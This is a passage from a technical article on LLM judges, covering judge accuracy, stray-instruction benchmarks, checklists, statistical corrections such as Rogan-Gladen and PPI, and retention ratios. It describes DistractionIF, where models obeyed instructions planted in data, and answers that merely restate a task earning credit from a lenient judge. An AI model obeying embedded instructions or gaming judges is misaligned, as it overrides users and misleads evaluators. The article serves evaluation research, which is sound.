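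Two experts who hadn't worked on the pairs agreed on 18 of 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of 60 misleading ones. Choosing at random would be right half the time. GPT-4's accuracy depended on its prompt:

| GPT-4's prompt | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| With general rules | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| With rules, reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% |
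| With rules and criteria it wrote for the instruction | 93.0% | 82.0% |
| With rules, its own criteria and its own reference answer | 96.0% | 82.8% |

One rule was that the judge should prioritise whether the answer honestly carried out the instruction. Adding this rule produced most of the improvement on misleading pairs. Asking the judge for written reasoning made it less accurate, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more attractive answer even more strongly.

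Weaker judges did no better than chance on the misleading pairs. Two reward models did worse than chance, picking the right answer only 31% and 38% of the time. One was trained on human preferences and the other on LLM preferences, so training on either kind can teach a model to favor an attractive answer over one that follows the instructions.

The judges tested were 2023 models, and current ones should do better. The misleading pairs were also chosen to be difficult, so they overstate how often a judge would fail in practice. The comparison between tests is still relevant. Different judges and prompts all performed about equally well on MT-Bench's human votes and two similar collections. Only LLMBar showed large differences between them, so a judge chosen for its agreement with ordinary human votes might measure instruction-following poorly.

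*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) objects that even LLMBar measures the wrong thing, because "preference does not indicate instruction following". LLMBar's labels identify the better of two answers but don't record how the other one broke the instruction. A judge could do well by picking the better-fitting answer and still be unable to tell whether a single answer complies. The paper therefore introduces VIFBench, with 820 examples that each contain one answer, a verdict on whether it satisfies the instruction, and labels for the individual constraints. This is closer to a pointwise judge's task.

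### When restating the task passes for doing it

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared human and LLM grades on single answers. Conditioning means pushing a model's output towards a topic, such as carrots, or away from toxic language. They studied methods including prompting, fine-tuning and changing the model's internal activations. OLMo2, a 32-billion-parameter model, graded the output from 0 to 2 on fluency, instruction-following and whether the conditioning had worked.

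To check the judge, the researchers graded 1,200 of the outputs themselves without knowing which method had produced them, plus 200 for the removal of toxic language. They measured agreement using linear kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point disagreement as twice as serious as a one-point disagreement.

| Criterion | Linear kappa | Same grade | One point apart | Two points apart |
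|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept removal | 0.856 | 172 | 28 | 0 |
| Concept injection | 0.779 | 992 | 141 | 55 |
| Fluency | 0.620 | 1,004 | 169 | 15 |
| Instruction-following | 0.456 | 817 | 326 | 45 |

In 176 of the disagreements about instruction-following, the person gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Macocco and colleagues inspected these cases and found mostly answers that restated the instruction or elaborated on it. For example, a model asked to "Explain a belief" wrote that a belief is "a deep, personal conviction or opinion". The judge accepted this as relevant, but the human raters thought the model should have explained a particular belief. Macocco and colleagues say that after accounting for this mismatch, agreement is close to that for the other criteria.

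The counts support them, since treating those 176 cases as agreements would give 993 matching grades, one more than for concept injection. But that comparison leaves out the judge's most common error on one criterion and not on the others. Those errors alone raise the average grade by about 0.15 on a scale that goes up to 2, and a model that often restates its instructions would benefit most.

The judge's prompt probably contributed, because it based the score only on how closely the text's topic was related to the instruction. By that standard, a definition of belief deserves a 2. But the prompt also assigned a 1 to text that only comments on the instruction or specifies it further. The human raters had the same instructions and seem to have given more weight to this second rule. A question such as "Does the text carry out the task?" would have tested instruction-following more directly.

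Some of the disagreement may also come from the tasks, since "Explain a belief" can reasonably mean either thing. The human raters agreed well with each other on a shared set of 30 outputs, but their average kappa of 0.82 covers all the criteria, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on instruction-following alone.

The judge also agreed more closely with people when it gave its grade before the explanation. Similarly, GPT-4 was less accurate on LLMBar when it reasoned first. Neither result shows that today's reasoning models have the same problem.

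### Telling the judge what counts as an instruction

A judge can also misread which parts of a prompt are instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu et al., 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a benchmark built around texts that contain stray requests. For example, a user might ask a model to translate a document that contains the note "Output as JSON". The note is part of the text, so the model should not switch to JSON.

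Each text contains three such distractions. The judge, GPT-4o, answers five yes-or-no questions: whether the model did the main task, whether it resisted each of the three distractions, and whether the format is intact. The model's response passes only if all five answers are yes. The judge's prompt describes the hidden distractions and states that the reference text is data, not instructions.

Su and colleagues manually checked 200 of the judge's verdicts for each of several models. They concluded that GPT-4o was reliable with this prompt, and that the remaining disagreements were rare, mostly borderline and not biased towards any family of models. This is encouraging, but without an agreement rate it can't be compared directly with the kappas in the conditioning study. The judge also had an easier task than most because it was told exactly which mistakes to look for, so the result doesn't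 show that it would detect a violation nobody had predicted.

The precise rubric matters because an answer that acts on a stray note can still look competent. Without extended reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66% of the tests and the largest passed 38%. The researchers think larger models are more likely to treat stray notes as requests. Without a precise rubric, a judge with the same tendency might have rewarded them for doing so.

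Constraint checks by code may miss this kind of failure. When Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ignore distractions, its pass rate rose from 60.0% to 75.5% on the version of the test that puts the main task in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. Its scores on IFEval and IFBench each rose by less than one point, from 82.1 to 83.0 and from 28.6 to 29.3.

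### Checklists against overall grades

The main argument for a checklist is that a pleasant tone can't make up for a missed instruction. In the water notice example, friendliness might raise the overall grade, but it doesn't change the answer to "Does it have exactly two sentences?" A checklist also makes errors easier to find, because a person can check a yes-or-no answer much faster than they can work out why a judge gave a 7.

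LLMBar supports a weaker version of this argument. Writing criteria for each instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy on misleading pairs by only 1.2 points beyond what the general rules achieved. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the judge that following the instruction matters most, which a prompt for an overall grade can also do. But GPT-4 gave one verdict on each pair, so the test doesn't measure the effect of grading each requirement separately.

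The most serious drawback of a checklist is that it can leave something out. If the list for the flower-shop question covers only keywords, length and highlighting, the nonsense answer passes. Adding "Does the answer give the best price and the profit?" would fix this case, but only if someone thinks to include it.

Longer lists aren't always better. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics that LLMs had written to help predict which of two answers people prefer. Most rubrics had at least seven items, and many items overlapped. Deleting some items at random and retraining the judge changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points, from a baseline of 95.65%. But this result is about predicting preferences. When the judge is measuring instruction-following, a requirement that the user stated explicitly should stay on the list even if it rarely affects which answer people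 prefer.

If a score is the share of checklist items met, overlapping items also distort the weights. When two items cover politeness in different words, politeness counts twice. Even without overlap, equal weights can give strange results. A translation into the wrong language would score 80% if it met the other four requirements. Requiring all five for a pass avoids this, but then a missing heading counts as much as the wrong language.

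Requiring a response to pass every item on a checklist also compounds the judge's errors. Suppose the judge assesses each item correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect response then passes a five-item list only 77% of the time, and a ten-item list 60% of the time. A response that breaks one of five requirements passes about 4% of the time. If 60% of a model's responses are perfect and the rest each break one of five requirements, the measured pass rate will be 48%. Two benchmarks with checklists of different lengths can therefore give different scores to models that follow instructions equally well.

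Checklists don't help when the judge can't answer the questions on them. Zeng and colleagues found that judges had trouble with instructions that required particular combinations of words, though better prompts helped. Counting words, letters or sentences is a similar task. Newer judges are probably better at it, but there's little reason to rely on them when a program counts the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run. For the water notice, code could count the sentences while the judge decides whether the second one amounts to an apology. A separate grade for overall quality would show whether a model that follows instructions more often also writes worse answers than before.

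## Correcting judge scores with a human-labelled sample

Researchers can use human labels to measure how often a judge is wrong, then use those error rates to correct its scores. The corrected score estimates what the human raters would have said about every answer, so it reflects any mistakes they make.

### How judge errors change the pass rate

The simplest case is a judge that marks each answer good or bad. Let *t* be the true rate, the share of a model's answers that people would label good. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good answers that the judge passes. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge passes some good answers, *q*₁*t* of the total, and also some bad ones, (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*). Its pass rate *p* is therefore expected to be:

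*p* = *q*₁*t* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *t*) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*t* + (1 − *q*₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The formula becomes *p* = 0.6*t* + 0.3:

| True rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

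When the true pass rate is 75%, the judge's errors cancel. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge fails 75 of the 750 good ones and passes 75 of the 250 bad ones. When the true rate is below 75%, the judge overstates it because there are more bad answers to pass by mistake, and when the true rate is above 75%, the judge understates it.

The judge also shrinks differences between models. If two models' true rates differ by 10 points, their judge scores differ by only 6, and the ratio between the scores changes too. Some judges shrink differences much more. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore, had 14 LLMs check feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, a model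 that is right 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 93.9% and one that is right 70% of the time gets 89.7%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to about 4 points.

The same formula works for win rates if "good" means that people prefer the judged model's answer to the baseline's.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Solving the formula for *t* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

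*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The correction requires a judge that does better than chance (*q*₀ + *q*₁ > 1). Researchers estimate the two error rates from a calibration sample, a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

Suppose a judge passes 780 of 1,000 answers. On a separate calibration sample, it passes 90 of 100 answers that people labelled good and fails 70 of 100 that they labelled bad. The corrected rate is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.48/0.6, or 0.80.

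All three inputs are estimates, so the result is less certain than the pass rate alone. The delta method, a standard way to approximate the variance of a formula from the variances of its inputs, gives:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of judged answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration sample. The terms in the square brackets are:

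| Source of uncertainty | Size of term | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 judged answers | 0.00017 | 21% |
| Specificity, from 100 bad answers | 0.00008 | 10% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 good answers | 0.00058 | 69% |

They add up to 0.00083, and dividing by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0023 and a 95% interval of 0.80 ± 0.094. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 0.78 ± 0.026, an interval less than a third as wide. The sensitivity estimate contributes most of the variance because an error in it affects the 80% of answers that are good, while an error in the specificity estimate affects only the other 20%.

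For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one correct and one wrong verdict to each calibration group, and about two passes and two fails to the judged answers. In this example, the adjusted interval is 0.71 to 0.91, compared with 0.71 to 0.89 without the adjustment.

The uncorrected interval happens to contain 80% because the true rate is close to 75%, where the judge's errors cancel. If the true rate were 50%, the uncorrected interval would be about 60% ± 3 points. In simulations with this judge, Lee and colleagues found that the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

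Near the point where the judge's errors cancel, the correction can make the estimate less accurate. In the example, the raw pass rate is 2 points too low on average and has a typical error of about 2.4 points. The corrected rate is right on average, but its typical error is 4.8 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that epidemiologists have known about this problem since at least 2003. Researchers still need the calibration sample, because without one they don't know where the errors cancel.

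### How many labels to collect

Running the judge on more answers narrows the interval only a little. In the example, going from 1,000 to 100,000 judged answers shrinks it from ±0.094 to ±0.084, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. Reaching ±0.05 would take 10,000 judged answers and about 600 human labels, split evenly between good and bad answers.

It also helps to choose a better mix of labels. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten good and ten bad answers first, to get a rough idea of the judge's error rates, then dividing the remaining labels according to this rule:

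*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]

For the example, the rule suggests 66 bad answers and 134 good ones, which narrows the interval to ±0.088.

Collecting such a mix can take many labels. If only 20% of the answers are bad, finding 100 bad ones takes about 500 labels, and researchers could estimate the true rate to within ±0.035 from those 500 labels alone. Labelling only the answers the judge rejected would find bad ones faster, but it would make the judge seem better at catching them than it is. Rogan-Gladen makes more sense when researchers already have labelled answers from earlier work.

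Even 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers would give a margin of error of ±0.055 without any judge, narrower than the corrected judge's ±0.094. Lee and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited judged answers and equal sensitivity and specificity, the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone only if sensitivity and specificity are above about 85%. At 90%, it does better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

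Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration sample. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to rank models of similar strength.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers, and researchers calculate how far the human labels differ from the judge's on that sample:

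estimate = judge's average on the other answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

In the running example, suppose people label 200 random answers and call 80% of them good, while the judge passes 78% of the same answers. The average gap is 0.02. Adding it to the judge's pass rate of 0.78 on the other answers gives a corrected pass rate of 0.80.

The formula works for grades as well. If a judge's average grade is 7.4 on 1,000 answers, and on 100 other answers people average 6.6 and the judge 7.3, the gap is −0.7 and the corrected average is 6.7. Its variance is:

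variance = variance of the judge's grades/*n* + variance of the gaps/*m*

Here *m* is the number of labelled answers. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval is ±0.25. Human grades alone, with a standard deviation of 1.6, would give ±0.31. The interval widens when the gap varies from answer to answer, so a judge that is always exactly one point too generous would do no harm to the estimate.

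If the gaps vary a lot, PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

PPI++ is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. Researchers choose the λ that minimises the variance of the estimate, so with enough data PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone.

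Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all of these methods. Applied to the running example, with 200 randomly chosen labels and 1,000 other judged answers, they give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.089 |
| PPI | ±0.058 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.055 |
| PPI++ | ±0.047 |

The best λ here is 0.47. Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and doesn't use the fact that 80% of the random sample was good. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also show that no standard estimator can improve on PPI++ for pass-or-fail verdicts.

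Another option is to estimate the true rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make all the observed labels most probable. In large samples this is as precise as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained version that can also allow for a judge that is more accurate on some kinds of answers than others.

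For grades, Chen and colleagues improve on PPI++ by learning the average human score for each judge grade. If people give an average of 6 to answers the judge grades 8, the method counts each 8 as a 6, then adds the average remaining gap on the labelled sample. In tests with a simulated judge that used three grades, PPI, PPI++ and the new method all gave valid intervals when the steps between grades were unequal in true quality, but the new method's were the narrowest. Rogan-Gladen has no direct equivalent for continuous scores.

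The gains looked smaller on real data. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as the calibration sample. Across 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
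| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals cover most of the range from 0 to 1, so they are practically useless. PPI++ is far better, but the paper doesn't compare it with using the human votes alone. An ordinary 90% interval computed from only the 41 to 49 human votes would be 0.24 to 0.26 wide. Either the published PPI++ intervals are wider than necessary, or the judges' hundreds of extra verdicts added almost no information.

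### When the labelled answers come from somewhere else

PPI assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the ones being scored. The earlier calibration sample doesn't meet this assumption, because it has 100 good and 100 bad answers, while 80% of the answers being scored are good. People labelled 50% of the sample good and the judge passed 60%, so PPI would lower the judge's pass rate by 0.10, from 0.78 to 0.68, even though the true rate is 0.80. PPI++ would give about 0.59, because it relies even more on the sample's human average.

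Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.80. It uses separate judge error rates for good and bad answers, so the mix of good and bad in the calibration sample doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed.

This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption because researchers use the same judge and prompt for both, but the same judge can make different errors on different answers. A stronger model's mistakes may be subtler than those in an old calibration sample, so the judge may miss more of them. If the differences come from something measurable, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately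 for short and long answers. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between samples to future work.

The choice of method depends mostly on where the labels come from. If people can label a random sample of the answers being scored, PPI++ is more precise and needs fewer assumptions. If the only labels are for another model's answers, PPI++ can't be used without changes. Fiedler shows that it is then unbiased only if λ is 1/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), which turns it into Rogan-Gladen. In the example, this gives 0.50 + (0.78 − 0.60)/0.6, or 0.80 again.

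### Youden's J

The quantity *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which appears in the formula for the judge's pass rate and in the Rogan-Gladen estimate, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is good. Like Cohen's kappa, J is 0 for a judge that passes everything, however high its accuracy. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks them in the same order as J.

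A Rogan-Gladen correction amplifies errors more when J is smaller. The judge in the running example has a J of 0.6. A judge with the sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.25 found in the AICET study has a J of 0.21. At a true rate of 80%, with the same numbers of judged and labelled answers, this lower J would widen the interval from about ±0.09 to ±0.19.

Combining judges before correcting their scores may help. AICET rejected feedback if at least four of its 14 judges objected, and the largest error in any model's estimated rate was 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. A regression that modelled each judge's sensitivity and specificity reduced the largest error to 1.2%, but it required human labels for feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of work.

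Fiedler tested whether J shows when corrections are unreliable. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Because the exam has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true value. A random third of the questions served as the calibration sample.

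In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of this difference were:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

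The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's good answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When Fiedler applied Qwen's error rates to Gemma, the correction counted many of Gemma's rejected good answers as bad. The corrected score looked precise but was further from the truth than the raw score. J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, which was a clear warning sign. Using separate labels for Gemma removed the false precision, but J was so low that the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to use.

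PPI++ was the only method whose estimate had the right direction, but its interval still missed the true value. With a judge this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human-labelled sample. Fiedler used a single random split, so an unlucky sample could explain the miss.

An estimate can be wrong even when the diagnostics are good. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference within the range expected from chance. The models' true accuracies were almost the same, at 73.8% and 73.5%. But Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated a gap of about 1 point, with an interval that included the true value.

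A correct difference between two models doesn't show that their scores are right either. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, a difference of 2.5 points. The true accuracies were only 33.4% and 30.8%, a difference of 2.6 points, so the judge overstated both by about 39 points and the errors happened to cancel.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals for each model in a comparison, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Fiedler doesn't set a minimum J, which seems right because a judge good enough to detect a 20-point difference may be useless for a 2-point one. Checking J for each model requires labels for that model's answers, which removes much of the benefit of reusing old labels.

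### At most twice the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, even the best unbiased correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In that case, 200 labels combined with unlimited judge verdicts would give no more precision than 400 labels alone.

The proof first shows that the most the judge can multiply the value of each human label is:

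maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. PPI++ reaches this maximum when the number of judged answers is unlimited. The second step shows that if the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels is at least 50%, but no higher than the share of the model's answers that are good, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5 and the gain is at most 2.

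A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can be of little help when the model it grades is right 90% of the time. Suppose the judge catches all 10 bad answers in every 100 but also rejects 10 good ones. Half its rejections are wrong, and people still have to find out which ones. The gain is 1.8, meaning that adding the judge's scores can make the estimate as precise as 1.8 times as many human labels would. A judge that passes every answer also agrees with people 90% of the time, but its scores add no information.

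In the running example, the judge agrees with people on 86% of answers and the model is right on 80%, so the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model and the limit of 2 doesn't apply. A more general version of the theorem allows a gain of up to 2/ε if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, for ε up to 1. Here ε is 0.14/0.20, or 0.7, and the limit is about 2.9. The actual gain is 1.5, so the 200 labels combined with the judge's scores are about as informative as 300 labels alone.

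Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest gains on real benchmarks. On MMLU, where the judge's own answers served as the answer key, the maximum gain for pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and expert votes as the truth, the maximum gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the gain, but it stayed below 2 for models about as strong as the judge. Dorner and colleagues report that earlier studies of PPI rarely found gains above 50%.

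The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **Unbiased estimates.** Researchers who accept some bias can use fewer labels, but they then need another reason to believe that the bias is small.
- **Labels for one model's answers.** Reusing another model's labels is outside the theorem and could save far more, but it fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models, as they did in Fiedler's biology test.
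- **Random sampling.** Dividing the prompts into groups and sampling each one separately might do somewhat better. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with leading models, adding a judge to such a design still rarely gained more than a factor of 2.
- **A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model.** This is likely when a new model is stronger than any available judge. It may not hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a strong judge grades a small or damaged model.

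The last exception covers many tests of fine-tuned and compressed models, which are often much weaker than the judge. A strong judge could save more than half the labels in these tests, but only if its verdicts on the tested model's answers correlate closely enough with people's. Saving 80% of the labels would require a ρ² of 0.8, or a correlation of about 0.9.

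## Measuring what a modified model has kept

To measure how much of its earlier ability a model keeps after fine-tuning, compression or another change, researchers usually give the original and modified models the same prompts and have one judge score both sets of answers. They then combine the two scores into a single figure. The measured loss depends on how they combine the scores and on the judge's mistakes.

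### Ratios, differences and win rates

The most common figure is the retention ratio:

retention ratio = modified model's score / original model's score

The retention ratio divides the modified model's score by the original's, so equal scores give 100%. The score difference subtracts the original's score from the modified model's, so equal scores give 0. Researchers can also report the modified model's win rate against the original, where 50% means parity.

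A retention ratio, like the ratios to a baseline model, depends on where the scale starts, so it can't be read directly as the share of an ability that the model still has. If the original averages 8 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the modified model averages 6, the ratio is 75%. If the same grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the averages become 0.78 and 0.56, and the ratio falls to 71%. A model that wrote only gibberish would earn the lowest grade on every answer, which would give it a ratio of 12.5% on the original scale and 0% on the rescaled one.

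When a grading scale starts at 1, dividing a score by the maximum overstates performance, most of all for low scores. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, by Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), a judge graded plans for using industrial software tools from 1 to 5. Without a description of the tools, an untrained model averaged 1.88, which is 38% of the maximum. The paper instead subtracts the minimum score of 1, which gives 0.88 out of a possible 4, or 22%. That better describes a model that never picked a correct tool.

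Multiple-choice tests have a similar floor, because guessing among four options scores 25% on average. In the same study, fine-tuning lowered a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on general questions from 75% to 46%, which the paper reports as 61% retention. But the original model scored 50 points above guessing and the modified model only 21, so the modified model kept 42% of the original's margin over guessing.

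The ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. Suppose the share of a model's claims that are unsupported rises from 5% to 10%. The supported share falls from 95% to 90%, which gives a retention ratio of about 95%, even though the rate of unsupported claims has doubled.

Score differences don't depend on where the scale starts, but readers need to know the scale's length to interpret them. Publishing the raw scores of both the original and the modified model solves most of these problems, since readers can then calculate whichever figure they need.

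A win rate measures how often the modified model does worse, but not by how much. If 5% of its answers are gibberish and the rest are as good as before, its win rate is 47.5%, which looks close to parity. If every answer is slightly duller and the judge notices each time, the win rate is 0%, even though the average grade may have fallen by only half a point.

### How judge errors hide a loss

Judge errors usually make a loss look smaller. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, whose pass rate is 0.6 times the true rate plus 0.3. If fine-tuning reduces a model's share of good answers from 80% to 60%, the results are:

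| | Original | Modified | Difference | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 75% |
| Judge's pass rate | 78% | 66% | 12 points | 85% |

The judge passes 30% of bad answers, which creates another floor. A model with no good answers left would still get a pass rate of 30% and a retention ratio of 38%.

Subtracting this floor from both pass rates gives the true ratio: (66 − 30)/(78 − 30) = 75%. The Rogan-Gladen correction also divides both rates by the same number, here 0.6, which cancels in the ratio. Researchers can therefore correct a retention ratio if they know only how often the judge passes bad answers. They need both error rates to correct the difference, because the measured 12 points must be divided by 0.6 to give 20.

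Both corrections fail if the modification changes the judge's error rates. If the modified model's mistakes are more fluent, the judge might pass 50% of the model's bad answers instead of 30%. The model's pass rate would then be 74%, and the retention ratio would appear to be 95%.

A judge whose error rates differ between the original and modified models can also make it look as if capability was lost when it wasn't. Suppose 80% of the modified model's answers are still good, but the judge passes only 75% of the good ones because they have become shorter. The pass rate is again 66%, the same as when the model really had lost 20 points.

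In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal and medical data and measured what else changed. After instruction fine-tuning on the legal data, verbosity fell by 36% in the Llama models and 39% in the Gemma models. A judge that favours longer answers could mistake part of that change for a loss of ability.

### MT-Bench before and after a change

Researchers used MT-Bench to check for side effects in early work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. The 2024 study that introduced WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, used MMLU to check general knowledge and MT-Bench to check conversation. MT-Bench is a sensible way to detect whether a model can no longer hold a conversation, but a poor way to detect whether it has lost ordinary biology along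 with the dangerous parts, because only ten of the 80 questions concern science and technology.

Wang and colleagues use the same pair of tests for model organisms, the models that researchers train to show an odd behaviour. Their MT-Bench measure is a retention ratio with a cap:

score = min(organism's MT-Bench score / original's MT-Bench score, 1)

The study's 85.7% average comes from 80 organisms built on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that scored 7.5 on MT-Bench. Other researchers had trained each organism to answer yes or no to questions about buying cars according to a hidden rule, which was a decision tree with one to four levels. Organisms with one-level rules averaged 6.7 on MT-Bench, and those with four-level rules averaged 5.9. If the scale started at 0 instead of 1, the 85.7% average would be about 83%.

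The training method caused much of this loss. Wang and colleagues taught the same 80 rules to fresh copies of the model with DPO, a form of preference training, instead of ordinary fine-tuning. Each copy had to apply its rule correctly at least 95% of the time. These copies kept between 92% and 95% of the original MT-Bench score, depending on the depth of the rule.

MT-Bench also showed damage that MMLU did not. Three organisms with ordinary web text mixed into their training data scored 4.6 or 4.7 on MT-Bench, less than two-thirds of the original model's score, but kept about 98% or more of its MMLU accuracy.

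### Capping the ratio at 1

Wang and colleagues cap the ratio because some organisms happen to score higher than the original model. Without a cap, a model that scored 110% of the original on one test and 90% on another would average 100%, which would hide the loss.

But capping biases the average downwards when scores are noisy. Suppose several models have lost nothing and their measured ratios vary around 100% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The cap lowers every ratio above 100% to 100% and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average falls to about 98%. A reported loss of 2% could therefore come entirely from the cap.

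The cap also hides how far above the original a model scored. Wang and colleagues trained another set of organisms to make biased medical decisions. Thirty-four of them learned their bias through DPO with general chat data mixed in, and their average capped score was 1.000 for each of the three biases. They may have matched the original or beaten it by a wide margin. The paper also gives raw scores for organisms based on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. One of these scored 5.59 and the original scored 5.34, an uncapped ratio of 105%. The gain may be noise, because the 95% interval for the organism's score is ±0.59.

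### MT-Bench scores and interpretability results

A retention ratio would be more useful if it predicted something beyond the benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested whether organisms that had kept more of their abilities were easier to study with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. One tool, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. An LLM agent used each tool's output and ten examples of the organism's decisions to work out the hidden car-buying rule.

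For each of the 80 rules, the researchers compared the original organism with a copy they had trained using DPO. The logit lens tended to improve most where the copy had recovered most on MT-Bench and MMLU. Changes in these two scores and in two measures of how natural the organism seemed together explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement beyond the effect of the rule's depth. MT-Bench and MMLU had equal weight. Only one of the other eight methods showed a statistically reliable link, and it disappeared when the researchers left out any one of certain organisms.

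Comparing organisms with different rules can be misleading. Across the 80 original organisms, the agent guessed the rule more accurately for those with higher MT-Bench scores, even when it saw only the ten examples and no tool output, so the organism's conversational ability couldn't have helped it. Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to the rules themselves, because a simple rule is both easier to guess and less damaging for a model to learn.

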